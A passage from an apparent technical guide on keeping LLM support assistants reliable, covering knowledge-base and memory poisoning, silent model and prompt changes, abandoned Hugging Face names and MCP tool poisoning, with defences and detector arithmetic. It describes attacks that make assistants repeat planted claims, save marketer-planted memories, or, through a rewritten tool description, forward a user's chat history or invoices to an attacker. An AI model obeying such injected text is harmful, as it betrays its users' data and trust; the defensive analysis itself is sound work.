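Another finding was a flaw in the code that prepared GitHub discussions. The code removed standard boilerplate by deleting everything between an opening phrase and a closing phrase, but it looked for the last closing phrase in the discussion instead of the next one. If a discussion contained the boilerplate, a commenter could add a second closing phrase at the end and make the code delete every comment between the two closing phrases.

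The same code joined each discussion into one long text, with heading lines for the title, date, author and status. A commenter could type those heading lines into a comment, and the text below them would then look like a separate discussion by any author the attacker chose, including an Astronomer employee. Developers often tell software to trust statements from the vendor's staff, and this forgery gets around that rule. Trail of Bits rated it low in severity, probably because the forged comment stays in public view, where someone may notice it.

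The other two findings were about theft and cost. The software connecting Ask Astro to its database mishandled some quotation marks, so an attacker could use a specially written question to read documents from a second collection in the same database. The attacker could not change anything this way, but the flaw matters to an operator that keeps public and private documents together. Users could also get the model that rewords questions to write very long outputs, which would increase the operator's bill but not produce false answers.

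Developers fixed the problems with forged discussions and the database software. The audit reports no fix for the missing deletion check, which the auditors attribute mainly to Ask Astro being a demonstration project.

Trail of Bits recommends promptly applying any deletion or correction at the source to the knowledge base. It also recommends using real documents, odd cases and simulated attacks to test every step that processes text. A test discussion with two closing phrases would have exposed the boilerplate fault.

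The auditors warn against relying on the source's own moderators, even if the job copies their decisions perfectly, because moderators may have different goals. A forum moderator removes spam and insults, but may leave up a polite answer that omits the backup step, or one that was right for a five-year-old version of the software. Operators therefore need people who keep reviewing the knowledge base itself, and a record of their changes.

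### Planted pages that assistants have repeated

Ask Astro's auditors showed what an attacker could do. Public assistants that search the web have also repeated planted text in documented cases, but those cases did not involve a company's own knowledge base.

In 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on his own little-visited website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries were repeating the claim, he says in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. During the interview, the presenter searched for traffic police who are good at hula-hooping, and Google's summary named officers Germain had invented on another page.

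A Business Insider reporter then tried to take the hot-dog title from Germain with a page about a later contest, but failed. Germain thinks the main reason is that several other pages already repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which said the claim was false. If he is right, a correction that repeats a false claim can make the claim easier to find.

An earlier case took longer. In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg posted two blog entries and two research papers about bixonimania, an eye disease they had made up. One of the papers said outright that the whole thing was invented. By April, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were nevertheless describing the disease as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

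Criminals now use this method to make money. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reported on 28 September 2026 that researchers in Israel had found campaigns that plant false customer-service numbers for 374 well-known brands, mostly airlines, travel sites and banks. People who call reach a convincing call centre that overcharges them. Thousands of new posts appear each day, and assistants continue to draw on archived copies after a site removes the original. The article doesn't state how long a planted number takes to appear in an assistant's answers, and the figure of 374 counts the brands targeted, not the customers who lost money.

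Planting false stories doesn't always work. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots repeated the stories uncritically less often than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

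The difference is probably due partly to how much other text exists on each topic. Journalists and fact-checkers have written a lot about state propaganda, but nobody had written about hot-dog contests in South Dakota before Germain did. The experiments with added correct text also support this explanation. Much of what customers ask the accounting company is closer to the hot-dog case, because only the company and its forum write about it.

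### Hacked sites, staff accounts and connectors

Ranking sources by reputation doesn't help once an attacker has compromised a reputable one. The Points Guy's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) describes scammers who break into the websites of universities, charities and government bodies. They add PDF files containing false airline phone numbers and hide the files from the sites' administrators. Google's AI answers have presented these numbers as official. One traveller called a number that Google displayed and soon found a $4,500 charge on her card.

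A waiting period would not catch such a file, because the administrators don't know it is there. A hash would not catch it either, because the file is new and has no earlier version to compare with. An operator can do better by approving particular sections of a site instead of the whole address, so that a PDF in an unexpected folder goes to a person for review. The operator can also compare every phone number, payment detail and download link in new text with its own list. That check needs no judgement about writing style, but the software first has to convert unusual characters to plain digits, because scammers like those in the Globes report put emojis and special characters into their phone numbers to get past filters.

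An attacker with a stolen staff password could edit the accounting company's manual itself, which would outrank any forum post. The risk is greater with a connector, which is software that logs in to another system, such as a shared drive or a ticket system, and copies documents from it. If it copies a whole shared drive, everyone who can save a file there can also change what the assistant tells customers.

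*Mitigating Security Risks in Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) LLM Applications* (Huang, 2023) recommends limiting write access to the database by role, validating data before it goes in, and auditing the system regularly. This advice is sensible but general, and it comes without test results. The accounting company could apply it by letting the connector read only a folder of finished documents and by having a second person approve any edit to a procedure that can destroy data. The ingestion job could also raise an alarm when an account behaves unusually, for instance when a writer who usually edits three pages a month edits 60 in one night. None of this protects the index from someone who can write to it directly, so only the ingestion job and very few people should have that permission.

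### The assistant's own answers

Even without an attacker, a support assistant's answers can become its own sources. Staff paste them into support tickets, the company closes the tickets, and the nightly job adds them to the knowledge base. If one answer in a hundred takes this route, the assistant wrote 200 of the 4,000 chunks in a night's run. A mistake in one of those answers becomes a source that the assistant can draw on, and each time it repeats the mistake it may create another. Defences that accept whatever most passages agree on would then favour the error.

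Something similar happened with bixonimania when scientists cited the invented papers in their own work. A reader looking for a second source could then have found one that relied on those same papers.

The simplest check is to label text when the assistant writes it. The ticket system records which replies came from the assistant, and the job leaves them out unless a staff member has confirmed that the fix worked. Customers also copy answers onto the forum, where they have no label. The company can catch many of these by comparing new posts with its log of past answers and holding close matches. If an answer is worth keeping, it is better for a writer to check it and put it in the manual, where it will have an owner who can correct it.

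### Notes in a user's memory

Attackers can also poison the notes that an assistant with long-term memory keeps about each user. According to the OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), researchers including Johann Rehberger planted false data in Gemini's long-term memory using instructions that were hidden in outside content and took effect only later in the conversation. *Sleeper Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes memory as a long-term target, since one planted note can influence many later conversations.

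Companies already try to plant recommendations in AI assistants for marketing. Microsoft researchers (2026) examined links in email over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to do this. Most were in buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. The button opened the user's own assistant with a pre-written prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, including a security vendor. Free software lets any website add such a button.

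Microsoft doesn't say how many of the 50 prompts worked. Success varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported methods no longer worked on Microsoft's Copilot. A successful note could do more than promote one firm, because an assistant that remembers a website as authoritative may also trust comments left there by strangers.

Microsoft suggests finding affected users by searching emails, chat messages and click records for links that open an assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". That search should find the prompts in this batch, but a marketer who reads the advice can choose other words.

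Controlling what the assistant may save is safer. The security company Forcepoint describes a gate between the conversation and the memory store. Each proposed note includes its source, date and risk score, and whether the user has confirmed it. The gate can reject a risky note, quarantine it or ask the user whether to save it. In one example, a web page claims that an unknown firm is the official emergency booking provider, and the note gets a risk score of 70. This is a vendor's design, and the description gives no error rates. Asking the user is also a weak safeguard if people click "yes" out of habit.

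If the accounting company's assistant keeps such notes, staff investigating a strange answer need to see the customer's notes as well as the retrieved chunks, because the knowledge base may be clean.

### An intake procedure

These checks can be combined into one procedure that runs after a document is fetched and before it is added to the index. The first step is to rank sources by who can write to them, which determines how much checking each one needs. The table shows one possible ranking for the accounting company. The waiting times are illustrative, and a company with a busier forum could shorten them.

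| Who can write to the source | Example | What happens before its text goes in |
|---|---|---|
| A few named writers, with a second person's approval | Official manual, release notes | Automatic screening, then the same night's run |
| Any member of staff | Internal wiki, shared drive | Screening; a person reads changes to risky procedures |
| An outside organisation | Partner's help site | One-day wait and second fetch, for new and changed pages |
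| Anyone with an account | Public forum, customer tickets | Three-day wait, second fetch and screening; a person reads anything about risky procedures |
| The assistant | Drafted replies | Nothing goes in until a person confirms it |

The software has to set the rank according to the connection through which the job fetched the text. If the software reads the author's name from the text itself, forgeries like Ask Astro's forged discussions can mislead it. The software should also keep the rank attached to each chunk, so that the assistant can prefer the manual when a forum post contradicts it.

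Next, the job records each document's address, the account that posted it, the times of both fetches, the hash and the parser version. These records take little storage and let staff find everything a suspicious account has contributed. The document then waits in quarantine, a separate store that the assistant cannot search. Keeping documents in the live index with an "unchecked" label would be less safe, because a single fault in the search filter could make all of them searchable.

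Automatic screening comes after the second fetch. Some checks are simple and dependable, such as comparing phone numbers with a list or comparing the text a person would see on the page with the text the parser extracted. The second comparison can reveal hidden text. Xu and colleagues list one attack toolkit that hides its content in this loading step. Other checks look for commands addressed to an AI model, groups of similar posts that arrive together, and statements that contradict a higher-ranked source.

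The earlier tests showed that screening for odd wording does little against fluent false text. Attackers also don't have to guess a customer's exact question. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues survey, 31 describe attacks with broader goals, such as targeting all future questions about a product or extracting as many private documents as possible. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers address such attacks.

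People then review some of the night's differences. Reading all 4,000 chunks at 30 seconds each would take more than 33 hours. If 2 per cent of them concern payments, deleting data or contact details, reading only those takes 40 minutes. The reviewer should see the old and new versions side by side, because a missing backup step is easy to overlook in a page that otherwise reads well. A rewrite of the licence procedure should be checked the same way, even if it comes from the company's own writers.

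After publication, the job has to keep checking for deletions. Comparing every document in the knowledge base with the current list at each source once a week will find deletions that a nightly run missed. The job should remove all of a deleted document's chunks, along with any cached copies the operator controls.

Automatic deletion has its own risks. An attacker who takes over a moderator's account could delete the good answers and leave the assistant with the bad one, and a source that is offline for an hour can look as though it has deleted everything. To prevent most of these problems, the deletion job can wait for a person to confirm if more than, say, 2 per cent of a source disappears in one night. The job can remove a single deleted forum post at once, since losing one post does less harm than keeping a false one.

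### What a detector can catch

Suppose five of the 4,000 chunks in a night's run are poisoned, and the company has a detector that catches 95 per cent of poisoned chunks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. These rates are assumptions, and generous ones for fluent text. The detector flags about 40 of the 3,995 clean chunks and on average 4.75 of the poisoned ones. Someone who reads the flagged chunks therefore finds that about one in nine is poisoned. In general, if a share p of the chunks is poisoned, the detector catches a share c of those and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

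share of flagged chunks that are poisoned = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

On most nights there is no attack, and all 40 alarms are false. At two minutes each, checking them takes a reviewer 80 minutes a night. After a few months, the reviewer may start approving the flagged documents without reading them, and the real catch rate will fall below 95 per cent.

If a check catches each poisoned chunk 95 per cent of the time and misses are independent, the chance of catching all five in a night's attack is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. At least one chunk therefore gets through on nearly one in four nights with such an attack, and one can be enough to change an answer.

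The five results are unlikely to be independent, though, if the same attacker wrote all five chunks in the same way. In the extreme case, the detector catches all five or none, depending on whether it detects the attacker's style. The chance of catching all five then rises from 77 to 95 per cent, but the chance of missing all five also rises, from about one in three million to one in 20. An attacker who can test drafts on a copy of the detector will do better still, because they can keep rewriting until all five pass.

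Source ranking makes the same detector more useful. If the forum supplies 400 of the night's chunks and all five poisoned ones are among them, running the detector on the forum alone produces about four false alarms instead of 40. More than half of the flagged chunks are then poisoned, so the reviewer has a good reason to read each one carefully. However, the detector no longer screens the manual, which an intruder with a staff password could alter, so the company still needs the phone-number check and second approval there.

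A second detector would also help if it made different mistakes. If it had the same rates as the first and its mistakes were fully independent, accepting a flag from either detector would give a 99 per cent chance of catching all five, with about 80 false alarms across the whole run. A second detector that looked for the same odd wording would add much less. Combining a detector that reads the text with a check on something else, such as the age of the account that posted it, is probably better. Testing the assistant's answers after the run can catch some of what both miss.

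### When the new document is urgent

A waiting period also delays true information. Suppose the company learns at 4 p.m. on Tuesday that its latest update erases customers' records, and publishes a notice warning them not to install it. Without a waiting period, the notice enters the knowledge base at 2 a.m. on Wednesday, after 10 hours. With a one-day wait, the notice is too recent for that run and enters at 2 a.m. on Thursday, after 34 hours. If 1 per cent of the day's 20,000 questions concern the update, and they arrive evenly, 200 more customers get an answer without the warning, and some of them will lose their records.

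This is a good reason to apply the waiting period only to sources that outsiders can write to. Notices from the company's own security team can skip both the wait and the nightly schedule if two people approve them. They have to give their approval through a separate channel, such as a phone call, because an attacker with one stolen password would try the fast route first.

A document can't qualify for this treatment on the basis of its own text. An attacker would label a false notice urgent, and some of the poisoned passages in earlier experiments worked by presenting a lie as a recent update. If someone on the forum warns that an update erases records, the job should alert an employee at once but keep the post in quarantine. The employee can check the claim and, if it is true, publish a short notice in the company's name.

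Warnings from other companies are harder to handle, because the accounting company can't approve a supplier's text before the supplier publishes it. If the maker of its database software announces a serious flaw, staff can add a two-sentence notice with a link to the supplier's page while the full document waits the usual period. The notice should have an expiry date, or the assistant may still be telling customers to avoid the update months after the company has repaired it.

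## Changes to the model and its surrounding software made without notice

The intake procedure covers only what enters the knowledge base, so it can't detect a change to the model, its serving software, its instructions or a connected tool.

Operators usually protect themselves with a version pin, which means requesting one dated model version instead of whichever is current. A pin keeps the model's weights the same, but most of the best-documented failures since 2025 happened in software that a pin doesn't affect.

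### What providers promise

OpenAI doesn't treat a change in a model's behaviour as a breaking change. *Backward compatibility*, a section of its August 2025 developer reference, gives the example of an operator moving from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to the August 2024 version. The same instructions could work differently on the two versions, so OpenAI advises operators to pin a version and write their own tests. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same, as when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

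However, a pinned version works only until the provider shuts it down. OpenAI can give less than the six months' notice described in its *Deprecations* if safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown. Private DevOps lists six dated versions of GPT-5 and o3 that OpenAI is shutting down in December 2026. The main GPT-5 version on that list dates from August 2025, so an operator that pinned it on release can use it for 16 months.

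Aliases don't spare an operator this work, because providers retire them too. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would retire two model names ending in "chat-latest". Retirement notices can also be unclear. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that a list of retirements included the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the dated version it pointed to. An operator that had pinned the dated version couldn't tell from the list whether it would be retired too.

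Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud and retires them on its own schedule. Under its terms from July 2025, Microsoft keeps a generally available model running for at least a year after launch. It retires models region by region, so two copies of the same assistant in different regions may lose their model on different days.

Azure moves some customers to a new model before the old one retires. *Azure Foundry model retirements page updated* (2026), an entry from a service that tracks retirement notices, gives 31 March 2026 as the retirement date for several GPT-4o deployments but 9 March as the start of automatic upgrades. An operator that planned around the retirement date could have been switched to an untested model three weeks earlier than it expected.

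The table compares these terms with those of Anthropic and Google.

| Provider | What stays fixed | What can change under the same name | Minimum notice | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A dated model version | The model behind an alias | Six months before retiring a generally available model, three for specialised variants; less for safety reasons | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | The weights behind a model ID | The serving software | 60 days before retiring a public model | Requests fail |
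| Google | A named version, until Google deprecates it | The model behind a "latest" alias | Two weeks before moving such an alias | In one case in 2026, requests went to a newer model |
| Microsoft, for OpenAI's models | A model version in a given deployment | Deployments that Microsoft upgrades automatically | 60 days before retiring a generally available model; 30 days before upgrading a preview | Requests fail, unless Microsoft has already upgraded the deployment |

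A pin therefore gives the accounting company a deadline for switching instead of an unannounced change. The company still has to test the replacement, but it can do so over several weeks and choose the day of the switch.

Users also have no guarantee that a pinned model is unchanged, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) points out. A provider could, for example, save money by quietly serving a quantized copy under the same name, with each weight rounded to fewer digits. The copy might do worse on tasks the company depends on.

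### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of changing models, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. It gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test asked whether a number was prime, using 500 primes and 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. Another asked how many "happy" numbers lay in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

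The researchers told the models to work step by step, then repeated the tests without that instruction. The table shows GPT-4's percentage of correct answers. The two figures for happy numbers without the instruction come from subtracting the reported gains from the scores with it.

| Test | Version | Told to work step by step | Asked only for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | March | 84.0 | 59.6 |
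| Prime or composite | June | 51.1 | 51.0 |
| Counting happy numbers | March | 83.6 | 27.0 |
| Counting happy numbers | June | 35.2 | 32.0 |

Most of the drop occurred because GPT-4 usually stopped writing out its working when told to work step by step. Its answers on the prime test averaged 638 characters in March but only about four in June, such as a bare "No". When asked only for the answer, the June version was 8.6 percentage points less accurate than the March version on primes but 5.0 points more accurate on happy numbers. With the step-by-step instruction, GPT-3.5 improved on both tests between March and June, from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent on primes and from 30.6 to 48.2 per cent on happy numbers.

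Many summaries give a more dramatic result, because the first version of the paper tested only primes. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a test on 500 composites with no factor below 30, in which the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. It argues that both versions were guessing and that the primes-only test favoured the one that guessed "prime".

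The revised paper, which includes 500 composites, largely supports this. The June version labelled 98.7 per cent of all the numbers composite. If the March version still got 97.6 per cent of the primes right, it must have correctly identified about 70 per cent of the composites to reach 84.0 per cent overall. About two-thirds of the composites in the range tested are even or end in 5, so it could have scored nearly as well by using the last digit to rule those out and labelling every other number prime.

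Even so, if the accounting company had tuned its instructions to the March version, it would have had to rewrite them for June, however capable the new model was. Pinning the March version would only have delayed this, because OpenAI kept dated versions for just a few months at the time. The study is therefore good evidence that a new version can break old instructions, but it doesn't show that OpenAI changed either version after labelling it.

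### Downloaded models and abandoned names

Some operators run an open-weight model on their own machines or through a cloud company, so no provider can switch them to a different model by changing where an alias points. They can still end up with a different model if their software downloads it by name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) shows how this happens on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models under names that combine the author's name with the model's.

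When an author deletes their Hugging Face account, the name becomes available again. An attacker can register it, upload a harmful model under the old model's name and wait for someone's software to download it. If the author deleted the model along with the account, downloads fail in the meantime and an operator may notice. If the author had moved the model to a new account first, Hugging Face redirects requests to it and downloads appear to work normally. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same request downloads the attacker's model.

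Saraf and Balassiano looked for abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offer models from Hugging Face. They registered one name from each catalogue and uploaded a model with a hidden program that connected back to their servers. When they deployed the models, they gained control of the environments running them. Google's was an isolated container with limited access to other systems, while Microsoft's gave them initial access to the customer's cloud account. They also found thousands of public software projects that refer to names an attacker could take.

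These were demonstrations, and the researchers removed their hidden programs afterwards. They told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have gone and blocks those models from being deployed. That leaves a gap of up to a day after an author leaves, and it doesn't protect people who download models directly from Hugging Face.

An operator can close the gap by adding a revision to the request, a long code that identifies one exact state of the model's files. An attacker's copy has a different code, so the download fails instead of bringing in the wrong model. If the operator also keeps a checked copy on its own storage, the assistant can restart even if the original has disappeared. Operators also need to search their code for forgotten references to models, since Saraf and Balassiano found model names in default settings and example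 files. A revision shows only that the operator is still getting the same model, which may have been unsafe from the start.

### Three faults in Claude's serving software

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers because of three overlapping faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the faults entirely to the software and machines that run the models, so pinning a model version would not have helped. The company denies ever lowering quality to cope with demand.

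On 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for an upcoming feature, which would let the model read up to a million tokens (words and word fragments) at once. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work between servers, which accidentally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent.

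About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Even a low rate can reach that many people if each of them sends a lot of messages. If every message has an independent 0.8 per cent chance of going astray, someone who sends 45 messages has a chance of

1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30

of being affected at least once. In reality the chances were not independent. After a wrong server had handled one request, it usually got the follow-ups as well, so some users had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. For the accounting company, 0.8 per cent would have meant 160 misrouted questions a day.

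The next fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally caused the models to give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change.

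The remaining fault was the hardest to find. To choose each token, the serving software ranks the candidates by probability and picks from the most likely ones. Parts of this calculation on the TPUs used different numerical precision, so they sometimes ranked different tokens first, and the most likely token could be left out altogether. Engineers had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a worse bug. A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, depending on how many requests the chips were processing together.

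That bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. The same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change in that model on 4 September. It reversed the change in Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported similar problems. The engineers could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. They then replaced the shortcut with an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

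Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations throughout, and tried changes on a small group of users first. These tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so it can still get full marks on a benchmark that checks only the final answer. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on evaluations with noisy scores. Each fault produced different symptoms at a different rate on different machines, so together the complaints looked random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change to the servers. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback.

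Anthropic said it would build more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Running them there should catch routing faults, which a test on a separate machine would miss. Anthropic also asked users to keep reporting problems, because their reports had helped it isolate the faults.

An operator's best protection would have been access to the same model through another company. On Amazon's cloud, misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004 per cent. Neither cloud had the other two faults. An operator that had already set up one of these as a backup could have switched when complaints rose, but only if it suspected the serving software. A second host also has its own retirement dates and faults.

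### Defaults and instructions in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code complained again in March 2026. This time the cause was in the application layer, which is the instructions, default settings and code that surround a model in a product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces the complaints to three changes. Operators that called Anthropic's models directly, with their own instructions, were not affected.

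The earliest change was to the default effort setting in Claude Code, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. High effort sometimes took so long that the screen seemed to freeze, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. A message inside the product explained the change, so it was not strictly unannounced. Most users kept the new default, and many of them found the tool less capable. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

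On 26 March it released a change meant to save money for users who returned to an old session. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later step, leaving only the latest part. The model then had no record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also made the software reprocess more text at each step, which probably explains why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

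The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left and come back to, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the staff who tried to reproduce it. The staff took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code together with related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

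Six days after that fix, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make the model less wordy. It limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool uses to 25 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the length limits on 20 April.

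The timing made these changes hard to tell apart, and to users they would have looked like one long, patchy decline in the model. The lower effort setting and the clearing bug were both active from 26 March to 7 April, but the bug affected only people who returned to idle sessions. Anthropic introduced the length limit after it had dealt with both, so users who had just seen the tool improve saw it get worse again.

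Pinning the model version doesn't prevent these changes, because the same version behaves differently with a different prompt or effort setting. An operator that builds its own product can avoid inheriting them by setting every value itself, even where its choice matches today's default. It can still make the same mistakes as Anthropic. For example, if the accounting company told its assistant to keep every answer under 100 words, the assistant might leave out the backup step.

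Anthropic now tests each prompt change on every model it affects and checks what individual lines do. It also plans longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, so they run into the same faults as customers.

### Altered instructions in Grok

Anthropic made its changes to improve a product, but someone with access to a system prompt can also misuse it. Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, had three incidents in 2025 involving altered prompts. Chauvin and colleagues attribute these to rogue employees or bad updates.

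In February, Grok briefly left out unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, said that a rogue employee had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation, according to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). xAI reversed the change when users began pointing it out.

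At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered the prompt again. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI called this an unauthorised modification that broke its internal policies. It didn't name the person responsible, but its remedies were aimed at its own staff. In the third incident, in July, xAI withdrew changes to the prompt after Grok gave racist answers, The Decoder (2025) reported.

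After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts and a log of changes. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI was also introducing safeguards to stop employees from changing Grok without a review. Publishing prompts helps outsiders notice changes only if the published prompt is the one in use. Required review is probably the stronger protection, provided that the system blocks unapproved prompts.

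The accounting company can enforce this with a hash. When a second person approves a prompt, the release system saves the prompt's hash, and the assistant's software won't start with any text that doesn't match it. The company has to keep the hash somewhere the prompt's editors can't change it, or a rogue employee could replace both the prompt and the hash. The check also doesn't stop a bad change that two people approved in good faith, like Anthropic's length limit.

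### Tools that change after approval

Many assistants connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking models to other software. A program called an MCP server offers the tools and describes each one in ordinary language. The model reads these descriptions to decide when and how to use a tool, so whoever controls a description can give the model instructions, much as an attacker can with a poisoned document. Unlike the document, the description reaches the model even if no search returns it.

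Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) reported this weakness under the name "tool poisoning". PolicyLayer, a security vendor, describes one of Invariant Labs' demonstrations, in which a server offered a harmless fact-of-the-day tool. The second time it started, the server sent a different description of the tool, which told the assistant to use a separate WhatsApp tool to forward the user's chat history to the attacker. The user had approved the first description, and the software didn't ask for approval again.

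Microsoft (2026) describes a similar attack on a finance department whose assistant uses an outside tool to check suppliers' bank details. After an update, the tool's name and summary look the same, but its description now includes an instruction to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and send a summary with each check, supposedly to help detect fraud. An employee asks a routine question and gets a sensible answer, while the tool's server passes the invoices to a criminal. Each step uses permissions the assistant already had, so the attack may not set off an alarm.

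That case is an illustration, but Microsoft says attackers used such techniques against a growing range of business assistants in 2026. The company recommends reviewing a changed description as carefully as a changed system prompt, and requiring a person to approve actions such as sharing financial data.

MCP-Scan, a free scanner from Invariant Labs, can detect such a change by saving a hash of each tool and warning if the tool later differs. Microsoft's *MCP03* also recommends that operators keep a register of approved servers and versions, and review any change to a tool's description or behaviour. The accounting company could also switch off a changed tool until someone has read the new description.

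A tool's code can change while its description stays the same. In September 2025, the security company Koi found that a tool called postmark-mcp was sending a hidden copy of every email to an outside server. Its first 15 versions had worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code to send the copies. An assistant using the tool would still have seen each email go out successfully. Postmark, the email company whose name the tool used, says it had nothing to do with the tool and had never published one like it on npm, the public library that distributed it.

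The size of the theft is uncertain. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were losing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of the tool's 1,500 weekly downloads were in use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* counts just over 1,643 downloads in total before the tool's removal, which makes Koi's guess look high. It also dates the malicious version to 17 September, so the theft can't have gone on for long before Koi reported it.

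Pinning version 1.0.15 would have kept an operator's emails private, while installing each update automatically would have exposed them. Pinning a later version would have kept the malicious code in place. The developer deleted the tool from npm after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove it from machines already running it. Pinned tools also miss security fixes, so an operator has to read the changes in each new version before deciding whether to install it.

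None of this is possible for a tool that runs on someone else's server. The accounting company could check the hash of the tool's description and limit the data the tool receives, but the server's owner could rewrite the tool's code at any time.

### What each pin or hash covers

| Layer | Pin or hash | What it would have stopped | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a hosted model | Dated model version | The switch from the March to the June version of GPT-4, until the older one's shutdown | Retirement; a provider that changes the model behind a dated name |
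| Weights of a downloaded model | Exact revision, with a copy on the operator's own storage | An attacker taking over an abandoned name | A model that was already harmful when the operator chose it |
| Serving software | None | Nothing | Misrouting, corrupted output and faulty choice of tokens, as in August 2025 |
| Provider's application layer | None in the model version; an operator that builds its own product can set every value itself | The lower effort default and the length limit in Claude Code | Faults in any product the operator uses as supplied |
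| Operator's own instructions | Hash of the approved prompt, stored out of its editors' reach | An unapproved edit like those to Grok | A harmful edit that the reviewers approved |
| Tool descriptions | Hash of the approved text | The change in Invariant Labs' demonstration | The tool's code and the data it returns |
| Code of a tool the operator runs | Exact version and hash | The email theft, for anyone pinned to version 1.0.15 or earlier | Flaws that only a newer version fixes |
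| Code of a tool someone else runs | None | Nothing | Any change behind an unchanged description |

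## Updating a model's weights from new data and user feedback

Pins and hashes contain no information about what a new version of a model has learned, and some providers train new versions partly on data from people's use of earlier ones.

### Why a learned mistake is hard to remove

If the accounting company finds a false licence procedure in its knowledge base, it can delete the chunk, and the assistant stops retrieving it. Suppose the company had instead fine-tuned its model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. It used 50,000 old support tickets, 40 of which contained the false procedure. Training works through the tickets in small batches and adjusts the weights after each one:

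θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

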